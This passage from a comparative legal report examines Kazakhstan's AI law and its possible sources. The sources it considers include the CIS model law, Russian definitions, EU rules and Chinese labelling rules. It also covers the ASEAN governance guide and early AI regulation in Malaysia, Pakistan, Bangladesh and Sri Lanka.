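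The law also has local and regional sources. The national AI platform, which will store data and provide computing power, continues an earlier project, whose operator the government appointed in January 2024. The law places duties on the "owners" and "possessors" of AI systems, terms from the civil code, instead of on providers and deployers. Kazakhstan's Institute of Parliamentarism, which advises legislators, objected that the draft gave owners and possessors identical duties although the code distinguishes them. The final law kept both terms. It defines no role for developers, so a court may struggle to divide responsibility among an American model company, the local firm that adapted its model and the bank that uses the result.

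Kazakhstan's copyright rules for AI seem to come partly from the EU, though not from the AI Act. Companies may train models on protected works unless the rights holder has forbidden it in machine-readable form. A 2019 EU directive has a similar rule for online material. Works made with AI have copyright only if a human contributed creatively, and a prompt can itself be a protected work. Kazakhstan therefore rejected the idea behind Britain's clause on computer-generated works, which protects works that have no human author.

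Kazakhstan imposes fines for failing to disclose AI-generated content and for uses of AI that cause harm, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*. The fines for companies and individuals start at about $130 and reach $850, or $1,700 for repeat offences (EY, 2025). Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect bad publicity to worry banks and telecoms companies more than the fines will.

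In Kazakhstan, claims for compensation go through the ordinary civil code, which has no special rule on AI. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026), in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, propose making owners and operators liable without fault unless the victim acted intentionally or an outside event caused the harm. Germany has a similar rule for car keepers. They find that Kazakhstan's AI law largely follows Europe's approach to risk but is much more general, and they call it a framework law. N. N. Turetskiy, another Kazakh scholar they cite, instead sees it as an independent system of regulation.

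Kazakhstan has adopted a Digital Code, following the civil law practice of bringing a whole field into one text. An analysis published by Chambers finds inconsistencies between the code, the AI law and the data protection law. The Institute of Parliamentarism had warned that the relationship between the code and the AI law was unclear. A bill on AI in medicine passed its first reading on 25 November 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation*. Under the bill, doctors would remain responsible for diagnoses.

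### The post-Soviet model law

Kazakhstan also had a regional model available. The country belongs to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics whose assembly of parliamentarians writes non-binding model laws. The assembly's model civil code of the 1990s influenced several members' codes, including Armenia's and Kazakhstan's.

A Belarusian research institute wrote the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly's model law on AI. Ablameyko and colleagues (2024) presented its main provisions at a conference in Minsk on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament voted for the EU AI Act. The assembly adopted the law in April 2025, and members' parliaments were to receive it for use in national law, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025). IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards,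 Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) reports that Kazakh parliamentarians took part in the March committee meeting that approved the draft. Kazakhstan's own AI bill passed its first reading on 14 May.

The dates and the people involved are consistent with Kazakhstan having copied the draft model law, but the texts do not match well. Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, describe a draft that names operators, users, producers, developers and owners, and covers every stage from research to disposal. Kazakhstan's law leaves out producers and developers. The two Russian scholars also criticise the draft for giving everyone on its list the same duties, so that an investor who only funds research would have to manage risks at every stage of a system's life. Kazakhstan avoided this by giving owners and users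 separate duties.

Regional influence is clearest in the definition of AI. Kazakhstan's law defines it as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results "comparable to or superior to" those of human intellectual activity. Russia's national AI strategy uses nearly the same wording, and Uzbekistan's has a shorter version. The Kazakh draft lacked this comparison. The Institute of Parliamentarism criticised the draft definition and cited a 2020 Russian law that contains the comparison, although the institute proposed different wording. The definition therefore probably came from Russian legislation or policy, and the model law may also have contributed.

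Russia has not followed the model law's broad approach either. In July 2026 its president signed a law on large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The assembly seems aware that its influence is uncertain. IPA CIS reports that Andrey Klishas, who chairs a committee of Russia's upper house, stressed the need to assess how countries implement model laws.

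### Why five civil law places chose differently

Trade with the EU explains the differences no better than legal family does. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam all have free trade agreements with the EU, but Vietnam's AI law is the closest of the three to the EU's and Japan's is the furthest. South Korea and Japan also have EU adequacy decisions for personal data.

Government aims explain more than legal tradition does. Japan wanted companies to use AI more, and its officials were used to steering businesses with advice. South Korea wanted to help its own AI industry and reassure a public worried about deepfakes, and its act does some of both. One-party or dominant-party rule can speed up the passage of a foreign-inspired law, but it does not determine which foreign model the drafters choose. Kazakhstan's president called for a law in December 2024 and signed one eleven months later. Vietnam's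 ruling party also controls its legislature. Brazil's Congress, by contrast, has had an EU-style bill since 2023 and has still not passed it.

Legal family may affect how AI laws are written more than what they require. All five laws leave much of the detail to decrees or ministries, which suits countries with strong executives and a habit of writing general statutes. But Kenya's drafters, working in a common law system, also left their lists of risky uses to regulations, so this delegation is weak evidence of a civil law pattern.

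Asian AI laws are also becoming models for other countries. In a 2026 study of AI legislation, the research service of Ukraine's parliament examined the laws of Vietnam, South Korea and Japan, along with those of the EU, Peru and El Salvador. Ukraine wants to join the EU and will eventually have to apply the AI Act, but its legislators can look elsewhere for ways to organise support for industry.

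### China's influence

China is a major trading partner of all five, and Chinese companies supply many of the AI models used in the region, but Chinese wording is hard to find in the region's AI laws. Trade alone therefore does not explain how these laws spread. Chinese wording is hard to find partly because China has regulated AI through separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI rather than one statute that a foreign drafter could adapt. Chinese scholars did publish a complete draft law in 2024, which CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024) translates.

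If China influenced Kazakhstan's AI law, it most likely did so through its labelling rules. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content. Kazakhstan's law, signed two months later, allows people to distribute synthetic content only with a machine-readable mark and a warning that users can perceive. However, the EU AI Act also requires machine-readable marks and the disclosure of deepfakes, so Kazakhstan could have combined those two duties without drawing on China's rules.

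### The ASEAN guide

Southeast Asian governments agreed on a voluntary text before any of the five laws passed. ASEAN, the regional association, published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It advises companies on internal governance, how much human involvement a decision needs, the management of AI operations, and communication with customers and others. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework has the same four parts in the same order. ASEAN's 2025 supplement on generative AI covers the same nine subjects as Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI.

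Okolo and Raji count ASEAN's work among signs that regions outside the West are developing their own approaches. ASEAN's guide did originate in the region, but it is mostly the work of one member, Singapore. It brought a text from a common law country to civil law countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and to the Philippines, which has a mixed system. The guide could spread easily across legal families because it imposes no duties and so does not depend on a country's courts or regulators. Vietnam turned to the EU's categories instead when it wanted binding rules.

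### Asian members of the Commonwealth

Malaysia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka are at an earlier stage of regulating AI than the five places with AI statutes. Malaysia and Singapore are neighbours with common law, and their company laws were once identical, but Malaysia's voluntary AI guidelines of 2024 draw more directly on Microsoft's AI principles than on Singapore's framework. The first six of the guidelines' seven principles, from fairness to accountability, are in the same order as Microsoft's six. Malaysia added the seventh, the pursuit of human benefit and happiness.

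Malaysia is also preparing an AI governance bill, which ministers have described as risk-based. As Malaysia is a member of ASEAN, its drafters can draw on Singapore's ideas through the regional guide as well as directly. But neither Singapore nor Britain has a general AI statute to copy, so if the drafters want enforceable duties, they would have to look to the EU, South Korea or Vietnam.

An individual senator introduced Pakistan's AI bill in September 2024, and Kenya's bill later originated the same way. Pakistan's bill would create a national AI commission and allow fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $9 million), far above the maximum in South Korea. Many countries have proposed a national commission, so this feature does not show which foreign law, if any, the bill was modeled on. The bill has not become law, and the government has meanwhile concentrated on a national AI policy,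 which the Cabinet approved in July 2025.

In Bangladesh, ministers promised an AI law in 2024 and published a draft policy, but their government fell that August. Later governments have continued to work on AI policy. Sri Lanka, whose legal system combines English law with the Roman-Dutch law that Dutch colonists brought, has drafted an AI strategy but no detailed AI bill. Its 2022 data protection law already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions, following European ideas.

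None of the four has produced a text that can be compared line by line, as Kenya's and Kazakhstan's can. The three South Asian countries are outside ASEAN, and neighbouring India has no general AI law for them to copy.
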